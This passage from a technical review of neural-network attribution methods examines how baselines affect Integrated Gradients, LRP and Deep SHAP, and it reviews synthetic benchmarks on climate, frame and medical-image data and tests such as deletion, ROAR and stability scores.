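| Composite LRP with a flat rule | not tested | similar |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | similar |

Most of the methods whose heatmaps changed now highlighted only the outlines of the frames and gave the frames a score of zero. One of these was composite LRP, which had come closest to the correct heatmap before the shift. Someone who saw only these heatmaps could conclude that the network ignores the frames. The researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the shifted images and got very similar heatmaps, so the result does not depend on editing the biases by hand.

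Deep SHAP passed because it replaces features with values from the training data, which had shifted along with the input.

### What the shift test can't establish

A method can pass the shift test and still be poor. One that returned the same heatmap for every image would pass. Guided Backpropagation passed, though its heatmaps barely depend on the class. The gradient also passes, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

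The test also covers only one kind of transformation, as Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge. Rescaling a feature reverses the result for two of the methods. If a weather model's pressure input changes from hectopascals to pascals, its values become 100 times larger and the first-layer weights must become 100 times smaller. The gradient for pressure then falls to a hundredth, while the Input×Gradient score stays the same. A scientist whose unit changes involve both kinds of transformation can't rely on either method to give stable results.

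IG also fails partly because of how people use it. If the baseline shifts with the input, every point on the path shifts by the same amount, and the gradients and distances stay the same. IG then satisfies input invariance for any constant shift, including the checkerboard and the cat. If the baseline stays at zero, IG compares the digit with a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second. Input×Gradient and standard LRP are more limited, because they have no baseline the user can move.

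Normalising the data before computing attributions would undo a constant shift, as Kindermans and colleagues point out. But it also makes the average input the new zero, so the user has still chosen a baseline.

### When zero is the right score

There is a good case that a zero-valued feature should often receive zero attribution, because in many datasets zero means that something is absent. In the original frames images, the zeros were background pixels, and the correct heatmap gave them zero. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that ignorance to zero input, if anything, helped the methods there.

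The argument also applies to inputs other than images. An attribution relative to a baseline divides a change in output among the features, and a feature that is the same in the baseline and the input has no part in that change, so it should receive zero. IG and Shapley values computed from a single baseline both give it zero. In the Shapley calculation, replacing the feature with its baseline value changes nothing, so it adds nothing to any group of other features, and the average of these additions is zero.

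Shapley-based methods also have an explicit requirement, called missingness, that a missing feature get a score of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that the requirement concerns features that the explanation has marked as missing. A feature isn't missing just because its value is 0. A temperature of 0 °C is a measurement like any other, and Deep SHAP can give it a nonzero score if the training data contain other temperatures.

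Higgs and colleagues also describe a common situation in which a score near zero is correct. Scientists often standardise their data by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the mean, and Input×Gradient explains how the prediction differs from the prediction for average conditions. A variable close to its mean should get little credit for that difference.

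Without standardisation, a zero baseline may make no sense. Higgs and colleagues studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. In the original coordinates, the point where all three variables are zero is an equilibrium that the system never visits in the long run, so attributions relative to that point explain departures from a state that doesn't occur. The mean can have the same defect, since a system may never be in its average state.

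The argument for a zero score is weakest when a feature's absence is itself evidence. The gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 distinguish it from an 8, but those pixels score zero with a black baseline because they are black in the image too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, IG gives blood sugar no importance. That score is correct as a comparison with another patient whose blood sugar is 0, but a doctor would not want that comparison.

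The phrase "ignorant to zero input" combines two different problems. Input×Gradient and standard LRP can only measure contributions relative to a zero baseline, which is a limitation of the methods. With IG, the user can choose a better baseline, but any feature that matches it will still score zero.

### Four baselines for one temperature map

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, treat this dependence on the baseline as an advantage, because scientists can use different baselines to answer different questions. They write that even in a linear model without a constant, a feature contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which reduces to the familiar wᵢxᵢ when the baseline x′ᵢ is zero.

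They trained a small network on 70 of 80 runs of a climate model covering the years 1850 to 2100, and tested it on the other 10. The network's input is a map of one year's average temperatures, and its output is the global temperature averaged over all the runs. Averaging over the runs removes most natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, and leaves the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases. The network's average error was 0.068 °C. For the 2022 map from one of the runs, it predicted 15.4 °C, and the researchers explained this prediction with four baselines:

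| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Change to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | The zone from 55° S to 55° N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

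The first explanation shows little more than that the tropics and subtropics are warm. The second shows which regions the network uses to recognise global warming, which is probably what a climate scientist would want to know. The Himalayas are among the most important regions in the second explanation but not in the first.

A zero score is informative about the network only when the feature differs from the baseline. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific that 2022 lacked, but the explanation relative to 2025 did not highlight it. Mamalakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had correctly learned to ignore El Niño.

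IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for the same baseline, perhaps because the network was small and the task nearly linear. If we had compared their maps for different baselines, the methods would have wrongly appeared to disagree. Many comparisons of attribution methods risk this mistake because they include both methods with a built-in zero baseline and methods that use something else.

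### What each baseline hides

Mamalakis and colleagues think a single baseline should be enough for classifiers, because the classes already provide the alternatives. They follow Sundararajan and colleagues in recommending an input that contains no information, for which the network assigns equal probability to every class.

Finding such an input is harder than it sounds. Sturmfels and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions with a black baseline, and IG did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour. They went through several alternatives, each of which has a weakness of its own:

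| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A single colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| The most distant image, with each pixel set to black or white, whichever is further away | Reveals much of the original image, so it doesn't represent absence |
| A blurred copy of the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low, and fine detail scores high |
| One image of random noise | Pixels that match the noise by chance score low |
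| Many images of random noise, averaged | Needs more computation and treats neighbouring pixels as independent |
| Many training images, averaged | Needs more computation, and the paths pass through blends of unrelated images |

The last option, Expected Gradients, computes IG for many baselines drawn from the training data and averages the scores. A feature is then unlikely to match all the baselines. For a function that is a sum of separate terms, each feature's score is its term's value minus that term's average over the baselines. This also gives the answer Mamalakis and colleagues wanted for the sum of cosines. If the baselines are spread evenly over a full cycle, the average cosine is 0, and each feature at the origin gets 1 − 0 = 1.

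Even with averaging over baselines, a feature in a linear function still gets a score of zero when its value equals the baseline average. That zero is easier to defend, because the feature then contributes the same amount as it does on average across the baselines.

However, the baselines have to differ in the value they give the feature. Kamalov and colleagues use baselines that all lie between the original baseline and the input, so a feature with the same value in those two has that value in every baseline and still scores zero.

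Kim and colleagues' tests on 500 ImageNet images indicate how much the choice of baseline matters for ordinary photographs. They tested IG, Guided IG (a version of IG that adapts its path to the network) and their own method, Spectral IG, with three baselines. Their measure rewards methods whose highest-scoring pixels affect the output most when removed or restored.

| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
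|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled IG's score, a larger gain than switching to Guided IG with the zero image as the baseline. It also changed the ranking, with Guided IG first for the average colour and last for the blurred copy. A comparison that uses only one baseline may therefore measure how well each method suits that baseline.

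Expected Gradients brought little benefit in a comparison by Murphy and Shrestha. On ResNet-50, IG with a zero baseline placed 51.8 per cent of its positive relevance on the object and Expected Gradients placed 50.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The images were normalised, so zero was close to the average colour rather than black, which may explain why a zero baseline did no worse than real images.

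Murphy and Shrestha's method starts from a distribution instead of a single baseline. For tabular data, the distribution is the range of values each feature takes in the training set. This represents not knowing a feature's value more directly than any fixed number can, but it treats the features as independent and so includes combinations of values that never occur.

### Baselines for medical images

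This is a problem in medical images, where disease often shows up as something missing. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A zero baseline then matches the diseased region, so IG gives low scores to the area the doctor needs to examine.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore propose three conditions for a baseline. The network should detect almost no evidence of the disease in it, it should look like a real medical image, and it should be close to the original image. Together, these conditions mean that the baseline should show what the same patient would look like if healthy. The researchers generated such images with an autoencoder and a diffusion model. The autoencoder compresses the image and adjusts the compressed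 version until the classifier labels it healthy. The diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again while steering towards a healthy result, without using the classifier.

They tested the baselines on three datasets in which the diseased region had been outlined. The table shows the percentage of attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

| Baseline for IG | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
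|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| All ones | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The healthy versions did best overall, with the largest gain on the oesophagus recordings, where a zero baseline should do the most harm. On the brain scans, a zero baseline did almost as well as the healthy versions and much better than the other standard baselines. Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution fell outside the outline on all three datasets.

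The outline shows where a doctor sees the disease, but the network may rely on other parts of the image. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this when they deleted everything outside the outline from the zero-baseline heatmap. Removing pixels in the order given by this supposedly ideal map did not make the network's confidence fall especially fast. They couldn't tell whether the network was using information outside the outline or reacting to the unnatural images the test creates.

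A healthy baseline can also hide the kind of error that people use attribution methods to find. Suppose a classifier recognises diseased lungs by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, as the earlier classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. A model that creates the healthy baseline by changing only the lungs leaves the stamp as it was, so the stamp scores zero. Completeness offers a way to notice this. If the network's output hardly changes between the healthy version and the original, its evidence for the disease probably lies in something the two images share.

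## How did the methods score when the right answer was known?

A doctor's outline shows where a disease is, but not which pixels a network used to detect it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that no real-world image has a well-defined correct heatmap, because the answer depends on the model, which may have learned shortcuts that nobody expects. Researchers can get around this by writing down a function whose contributions they know, training a network to imitate it, and comparing the heatmaps with the known contributions.

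### A million invented ocean maps

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built such a benchmark from an additively separable function, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

They also required every term to be zero when its feature is zero. Feature i then contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to an all-zero baseline, regardless of the other features' values or how curved the terms are. The sum of cosines in the previous section is also separable, but it breaks this condition because cos 0 = 1, so its contributions were ambiguous.

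The features were sea surface temperatures at 458 points on a 10-degree grid, expressed as deviations from the seasonal norm. The researchers generated a million random maps in which the points were correlated as they are in real observations. They gave each point its own response, a line with five randomly placed kinks, and made the responses of neighbouring points similar. The sum of the 458 responses represented the climate of some region.

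A ReLU network with six fully connected hidden layers learned the function from 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained just over 99 per cent of the variance in the output, compared with 65 per cent for a linear regression. For each test map, the researchers computed the correlation between the heatmap and the known contributions.

The average was about 0.8 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients (IG), LRP with the z rule, and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output. It was about zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad, as expected for methods that measure sensitivity. Sensitivities can therefore be misleading when used in place of contributions.

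LRP-α1β0 matched the sizes of the contributions, regardless of sign, better than it matched the positive contributions alone, so it showed opposing features as supporting ones. In one example, it gave the whole Atlantic positive scores although the Atlantic had lowered the output. When the researchers applied the rule to a linear model, it highlighted only the features with positive contributions, so the sign error seems to need hidden layers. In the two-input network from the first section, for example, x₂ gets a positive score through h₁ although its net contribution is negative.

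### Why the best methods stopped at 0.8

The gap between 0.8 and a perfect 1 probably comes mostly from the network, not the methods. On the function F itself, occlusion and IG with a zero baseline return exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so both would score 1, but Input×Gradient would not. For example, if a response has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, IG correctly gives its value at x = 2 as 4, while Input×Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. Yet all three methods did about equally well on the trained network.

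Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the agreement could never be perfect, because the network only approximates F. Although the network explained 99 per cent of the variance, its contributions still differed noticeably from the known ones. The effect was stronger for the linear regression. Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, but its average correlation with the known contributions was only about 0.55, because the regression had not learned the right function.

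Correlated features are a likely reason. If two neighbouring points always have the same temperature, a network that uses only one of them predicts just as well as a network that uses both. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Correlated Features on Neural Network Attribution Methods in Geoscience* (2025) by generating maps with increasingly strong correlations between points. Stronger correlations made the heatmaps of separately trained networks differ more, apparently because the networks had learned very different patterns for the same task. Scoring groups of neighbouring points instead of single points brought the heatmaps much closer to the known contributions.

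Krell and colleagues suggest training several networks on real data and treating disagreement between their heatmaps as a warning that correlated features are affecting them. This would help a scientist who wants to learn about the climate and not just about one network, since a pattern that appears in only one of several equally accurate networks is weak evidence about the world.

### The frames experiment

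In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues moved on to convolutional networks that judged whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. Each image has 65 × 65 pixels, with a value of 1 on the frames and 0 elsewhere. The frames are random in number, size and position, and never overlap. The known contribution is +1 for every pixel of a square frame, −1 for every pixel of a circular frame and 0 for the background. The contributions sum to the square area minus the circular area, and the sign of this sum gives the correct class. All the signs are reversed for an explanation of the class "circular".

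The network had three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and then three fully connected layers. It learned from 450,000 images and classified slightly more than 99 per cent of another 50,000 correctly. The researchers used so many images because they wanted any errors in the heatmaps to come mainly from the methods.

They discuss two of the test images in detail, each with two square frames and one circular frame. The squares win by 270 pixels to 180 in one image, and the circle wins by 342 to 255 in the other. The heatmaps had these correlations with the known contributions:

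| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 |
| Composite LRP with a flat rule | about 0.7 |
| Input×Gradient, LRP-z, IG, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | 0.1–0.2 |

The gradient, SmoothGrad and PatternNet are missing because they do not estimate contributions.

We can calculate from the areas of the frames that a perfectly clean map showing all three in the same colour would have a correlation of 0.19 in the first image and 0.14 in the second. α1β0 scored in this range, so its missing signs are enough to explain its poor result.

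Input×Gradient gives the background zero, so its errors must lie on the frames. If its scores scatter around the correct +1 and −1 in a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means the scatter is about 1.5 times as large as the signal and about a quarter of the frame pixels have the wrong sign. For composite LRP, a correlation of 0.85 would mean about one pixel in twenty has the wrong sign.

However, a method can achieve a high correlation without finding opposing evidence. A map that showed only the winning frames would score 0.79 in the first image and 0.77 in the second, almost as high as composite LRP. Composite LRP's map is better evidence for the method than its score, because the map shows the losing frames in the opposite colour.

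All these correlations come from a few examples. Mamalakis and colleagues report that composite LRP consistently came first and α1β0 last over many images. But their paper describes the distribution of scores without showing it, whereas the 2021 paper included histograms for all 100,000 test maps. It is therefore hard to tell whether smaller differences, such as the one between PatternAttribution and Deep SHAP, would persist over many images.

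### Does every pixel of a frame count equally?

The frames task is only loosely an additively separable function, although an appendix to the 2022 paper presents it as another one. A pixel is worth +1 or −1 depending on whether its neighbours form a square or a circle, as the appendix notes. The pixels therefore do not contribute independently, and the argument that the 2021 answer was unique does not apply here.

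Equal shares are still a reasonable choice. If a frame counts towards the area only when all its pixels are present, those pixels are interchangeable and have equal Shapley values, so each pixel of a square frame gets exactly +1. This fairly divides the output of the rule that generated the labels.

The network may have learned a different rule. Its training labels showed only which class was larger, not the areas, and it might recognise a square mainly by its corners. If so, the corners should get higher scores than the sides, and a method that correctly showed this would lose marks.

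If the true contributions within each frame varied by half their average size, a perfect method would correlate at only 0.89 with the flat ±1 answer, while a method that spread each frame's relevance evenly would score 1. The benchmark therefore favours smooth maps such as those of composite LRP, and part of the "noise" in the Input×Gradient maps may reflect real differences in contribution. Erasing parts of frames and recording how the output changes would help to test this.

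The newer benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and similarly assumes that the network bases its decision on the shape. This assumption is plausible because the background gives no clue to the class, but it does not establish which parts of the shape the network uses.

### Counting atmospheric rivers

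Mamalakis and colleagues also tested whether the same problems appear with climate data. They trained a second network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, in simulated weather. Experts had marked the rivers on 456 daily world maps. The researchers cut each map into six images, using 2,370 for training and 366 for testing. The network used two wind components and the total water vapour to classify each image as containing no river, one river, or at least two. It was right in 62 per cent of cases.

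These heatmaps have no known right answer. The experts' markings can't serve as one, because the network may rely on weather patterns outside the rivers.

The researchers applied the methods to one correctly classified image with two rivers. For the west–east wind, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, IG and LRP-z gave maps too noisy to interpret. PatternNet highlighted every area where this wind was positive, and PatternAttribution mostly highlighted one of the two rivers. α1β0 and Deep Taylor gave their highest scores to the wind patterns near both rivers, and composite LRP and Deep SHAP showed the same patterns more clearly. Composite LRP with a flat rule produced two broad patches close to the marked rivers.

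Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, because the climate network is almost twice as deep as the network for the frames. They may be right, but the climate network also had about 190 times fewer training images, was far less accurate, and took continuous measurements as inputs instead of zeros and ones. Any of these differences could also make the gradients noisier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

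The researchers then asked why the network had rejected the answer "no rivers". The readable maps showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign. The researchers concluded that the features that convinced the network there were two rivers had also made it reject "no rivers". This is plausible, but the α1β0 map is weak evidence for it, because Sixt and colleagues showed that changing the class in a deep network can reverse the signs of an α1β0 heatmap but can hardly change its pattern. Composite LRP shares part of this weakness, since it uses α1β0 in all eight convolutional layers of this network. The Deep SHAP map is better evidence, because Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which did not have this problem.

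In the climate test, the methods disagree on realistic data much as they did on the frames, but the test can't show which of them is right. Anyone who prefers the maps that highlight the rivers is again judging by eye, and a network with 62 per cent accuracy may well have learned something other than the rivers.

### The verdicts on twelve methods

From the two tests and the formulas, Mamalakis and colleagues drew up a table of which methods have each property:

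| Method | Separates positive from negative | Withstands gradient shattering | Can credit a zero-valued feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP with a flat rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Composite LRP | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | yes |
| IG | yes | no | yes |
| Deep SHAP | yes | no | yes |
| PatternNet | no | yes | yes |
| PatternAttribution | no | yes | yes |
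| Input×Gradient | yes | no | no |
| LRP-z | yes | no | no |
| LRP-α1β0 | no | yes | no |
| Deep Taylor | no | yes | no |

Only composite LRP with a flat rule passes all three tests, but its map is coarse. In the climate network, for example, the flat rule shares relevance equally in the lowest layer, so the two winds and the water vapour at one location get the same score. A scientist can see which locations mattered to the network's output, but not whether wind or moisture mattered there.

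The verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. The formula for α1β0 prevents it from separating signs, so it fails on every network. The paper judged PatternAttribution to fail on the same property by looking at its heatmaps for a few examples, and the method might do better elsewhere. The verdicts on gradient shattering also depend largely on how noisy the maps looked, and the paper sets no threshold for too much noise.

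The "yes" for IG under zero-valued features applies only when the baseline is not zero. IG failed the shift test because this experiment used a baseline of zero.

Deep SHAP's "no" rating on gradient shattering is hard to reconcile with the climate test. IG's map became unreadable in the deeper network, and Deep SHAP's should have too if it were as vulnerable, but it was one of the clearer maps. Like DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP also relies less on the derivative at a single point. The "no" seems to come from the frames, where its maps were about as noisy as those of Input×Gradient.

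Deep SHAP was also at a disadvantage in the frames test, because the known contributions are defined relative to a blank baseline and Deep SHAP used values from the training images instead. The effect was probably small, since each pixel is likely to be blank in most of those images.

SmoothGrad probably did badly because of its settings. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that are either 0 or 1, although Smilkov and colleagues had recommended 10 to 20 per cent of the range. This much noise pushes about 31 per cent of the background pixels above 0.5. In the first example, that creates more than 1,100 false frame pixels, while about 310 real ones stay above 0.5. SmoothGrad therefore used gradients from images in which a person could hardly find the frames. Its maps were mostly negative for one image and mostly positive for the other, which makes it odd that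 SmoothGrad passes the sign criterion.

Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network and task. They somewhat favour the two composite rules and Deep SHAP for convolutional networks, and they recommend applying many methods and interpreting the results together. Using many methods is sensible if the user knows why they differ. Simply counting how many agree would be a mistake, because the twelve methods include two pairs of equivalent methods.

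### What later climate studies found

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to predict which decade a map of annual temperatures came from. A faithful heatmap should give the highest scores to the points that most affect the prediction. Among other tests, they replaced the highest-scoring points on the map and checked how often the predicted decade changed.

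Several earlier results were repeated in this test. Methods that estimate contributions did better than sensitivities. On the fully connected network, Input×Gradient, IG and LRP-z did best, as they had in 2021. α1β0 again did worse than these three.

The results for the convolutional network differed from those for the frames. Composite LRP had the most stable heatmaps under small changes to the input, but it and Deep SHAP were less faithful than Input×Gradient, IG and LRP-z. Bommer and colleagues think that composite LRP trades some faithfulness for maps that are easier to read.

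This result supports the suspicion that composite LRP led the frames test partly because the right answer there was a flat ±1, which favors smooth maps. But the network behind this result had only one convolutional layer, so there may have been little gradient noise for composite LRP to suppress. Neither study shows how faithful composite LRP is in a deep network.

Bommer and colleagues also doubt that a benchmark can supply an exact right answer. That would require either complete knowledge of how the network uses its inputs or a network built for the purpose. And because the methods define importance differently, each would need its own right answer.

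Higgs and colleagues studied the chaotic Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known, so they could compute the derivatives of the true forecast without using the network. They put these derivatives into the formulas for the gradient, Input×Gradient and IG to get a separate reference for each family of methods. They then compared the references with the heatmaps of a network that explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the forecasts.

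Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. The methods that estimate contributions matched the signs of their reference in 90 to 100 per cent of the cases compared. The gradient was almost uncorrelated with Input×Gradient and the LRP rules (between −0.08 and 0.02), much as in the 2021 benchmark.

α1β0 stood out again. The scores from the ε and γ rules had a correlation of 0.95 with those from Input×Gradient, but those from α1β0 only 0.68, although the researchers used the rule in just one layer. They advise against α1β0 when the output can be positive or negative. They have less objection when it can't be negative, as in a network that estimates the strength of radar echoes from storms.

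Another of their results weakens the assumption, behind both benchmarks by Mamalakis and colleagues, that a very accurate network must have learned nearly the right contributions. In the Lorenz system, the heatmaps agreed least with the references in the stable regions, where the network forecast best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. For the frames, 99 per cent accuracy therefore makes the ±1 answer plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and a heatmap that differs from that answer may still be faithful to the network.

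## How are the properties tested when the right answer is unknown?

When the correct contributions are unknown, researchers change the input or the weights and check whether the heatmap fits what the network then does. We can judge these tests on the two-input network from the first section, because we know its correct contributions at (1, 1) are (3, −1).

### Removing features in order of score

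The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the highest score, and averages the output over K steps:

D = (1/K) · Σₖ f(x without the features removed by step k)

A low average suggests that the method found the features that raised the output. The insertion test instead starts from a neutral image and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a high average is better.

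Both tests use only the order of the scores. On the two-input network, with zero as the neutral value, a test using the scores (3, −1) removes x₁ first, and the output goes from 2 to −1 to 0. The scores (3, 1) give the same order and therefore the same result, although the score for x₂ has the wrong sign.

Fidelity, also called faithfulness correlation, takes the size of the scores into account. It draws many random sets S of features and computes a correlation:

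fidelity = correlation of Σ Rᵢ (over i in S) with f(x) − f(x without S)

This test can miss a wrong sign too. In practice all the sets have the same size, so adding a constant to every score changes all the sums equally and doesn't affect the correlation. For example, the scores (5, 1) get the same correlation as (3, −1), even though the second score has the opposite sign.

Infidelity compares the two quantities directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), and for contributions it can take this form:

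infidelity = average over S of (Σ Rᵢ − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

If S contains every feature, the expression in the outer brackets is the completeness error. On the two-input network, the output falls by 3 without x₁, by −1 without x₂ and by 2 without both, which gives these results:

| Scores | Output during deletion | Infidelity | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), correct | 2, −1, 0 | 0 | yes |
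| (3, 1), absolute values | 2, −1, 0 | 2.67 | no |
| (1, 1), from α1β0 | depends on how the tie is broken | 2.67 | yes |
| (−1, 3), planted by shifting the inputs | 2, 3, 0 | 10.67 | yes |

Only infidelity separates the correct scores from all three wrong ones, but the result depends on how far the inputs move. Yeh and colleagues allow any random change to the input, with the scores expressed per unit of change. If the changes are tiny, the raw gradient does almost perfectly, however noisy it is. On the rippled function used earlier, infidelity favours (11, −9) when the changes are far below 0.001 and (1, 1) when they are about 0.1. It therefore penalises noisy gradients only when the changes are large.

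Removal tests can't show whether a zero-valued feature deserves credit if the neutral value is also zero, because replacing the feature then changes nothing. Any other neutral value favours some baselines over others. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images. Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black baseline had an average deletion score of 0.264, where lower is better. The paper's own method, Expected Gaussian IG, averages IG over 16 baselines of random noise and scored 0.090. Part of this advantage may arise because the noise is centred on mid-grey, which is close to the average colour used in the test.

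### Why negative scores distort retraining tests

Deleting pixels leaves grey holes unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method, because the deleted pixels held more of the useful information. Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

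Cai and colleagues trace this result to features with negative scores. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and a curved stroke occurs in 40 per cent of the images of A and 80 per cent of the images of B. The stroke is evidence for B, so it gets a positive score in images of B and a negative score in images of A. ROAR then deletes it from the images of B and leaves it in those of A, so any altered image that contains the stroke must belong to A. The retrained network does well because it uses this clue, which the test created.

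Cai and colleagues' theorem that deletion makes such a shared feature more informative about A is too general. A stroke found in 1 per cent of A's images would identify very few of them after the deletion, whereas its absence from most of A's images was informative before. The proof relies on an approximation that fails in such cases.

They also tested the reverse procedure, Keep and Retrain (KEAR), which keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, after each procedure removed 90 per cent of the features.

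| Images | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ROAR, lower is better | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Handwritten digits | KEAR, higher is better | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 photographs | ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
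| STL-10 photographs | KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, no method beat random deletion, and IG came last on the digits, where the 10 per cent of pixels with the lowest IG scores were enough for 97 per cent accuracy. Under KEAR, IG came first on all three datasets, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

This is weak evidence that IG is the best of the three, because Cai and colleagues expected IG, on theoretical grounds, to rank first, and they prefer KEAR partly because its ranking matches that expectation. In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues described another leak in retraining tests, in which the outline of the deleted area can reveal the class even when the remaining pixels don't.

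Deleting features by absolute score avoids the problem with signs. Cai and colleagues tried this in a version that needs less computation because it retrains only the last layer, on a tenth of the data. On the digits, deletion by IG reduced accuracy to 11.35 per cent, the same as always guessing the most common digit, while random deletion left it at 32.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, however, none of the three methods did better than random deletion, so signs can't be the only problem. Deletion also leaves in place informative features that the network ignores because they duplicate others, whatever their sign.

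### Does a stability score measure the method or the network?

Stability tests bear most directly on noisy gradients. A common version, maximum sensitivity, looks for the largest change in the heatmap R when the input changes slightly:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖R(x̃) − R(x)‖, over all x̃ within a small distance of x

The test says nothing about signs or zero-valued features, and a constant heatmap gets a perfect score, as it does on the shift test.

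Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that such scores measure the network as well as the attribution method. A heatmap ought to change when the prediction changes. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85 per cent.

To test this, they trained two networks on each of three datasets, one properly and the other for only one or two passes through the data. A version of maximum sensitivity that compares an image with nearby training images ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, IG was the least stable method for the properly trained network but the fourth most stable for the briefly trained one. On chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last.

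Their alternative averages the change in the heatmap only over inputs for which the logit of the predicted class stays within δ of its original value. They train a separate generator for each image to produce these inputs. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for good and bad networks.

The argument against the older scores is sound, but the replacement also has problems. Equal outputs don't imply equal contributions. The two-input network outputs 2 at both (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.4), yet the correct contributions are (3, −1) at the first point and (2.4, −0.4) at the second. The new measure would count this correct difference as instability. The limit δ is also loose. It is 5 in the paper's examples, and a rise of 5 in one logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds of that class by about 148. The formula also favours methods that give small scores, whatever the network,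 which may be one reason the order of the methods never changed.

The experiments also suggest a possible trade-off between stability and fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity, while IG and Input×Gradient were less stable but had higher fidelity.

### The dispute over randomised weights

Sixt and colleagues randomised a network's weights from the last layer down, using a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. A heatmap that hardly changes under this test can't depend much on what the network learned. In the 2018 study, some methods' heatmaps barely changed, and IG also looked insensitive in some comparisons.

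Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the result for IG came from how the heatmaps were compared. The comparison ignored the signs and included pixels that always score zero because they match the baseline. Suppose that 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black, as is the baseline, and that randomising the weights gives the other pixels scores that have random signs and are unrelated to the original ones. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two heatmaps is still about 0.98, because the same pixels score zero in both. Either restoring the signs or leaving out the black pixels brings the correlation to 0.

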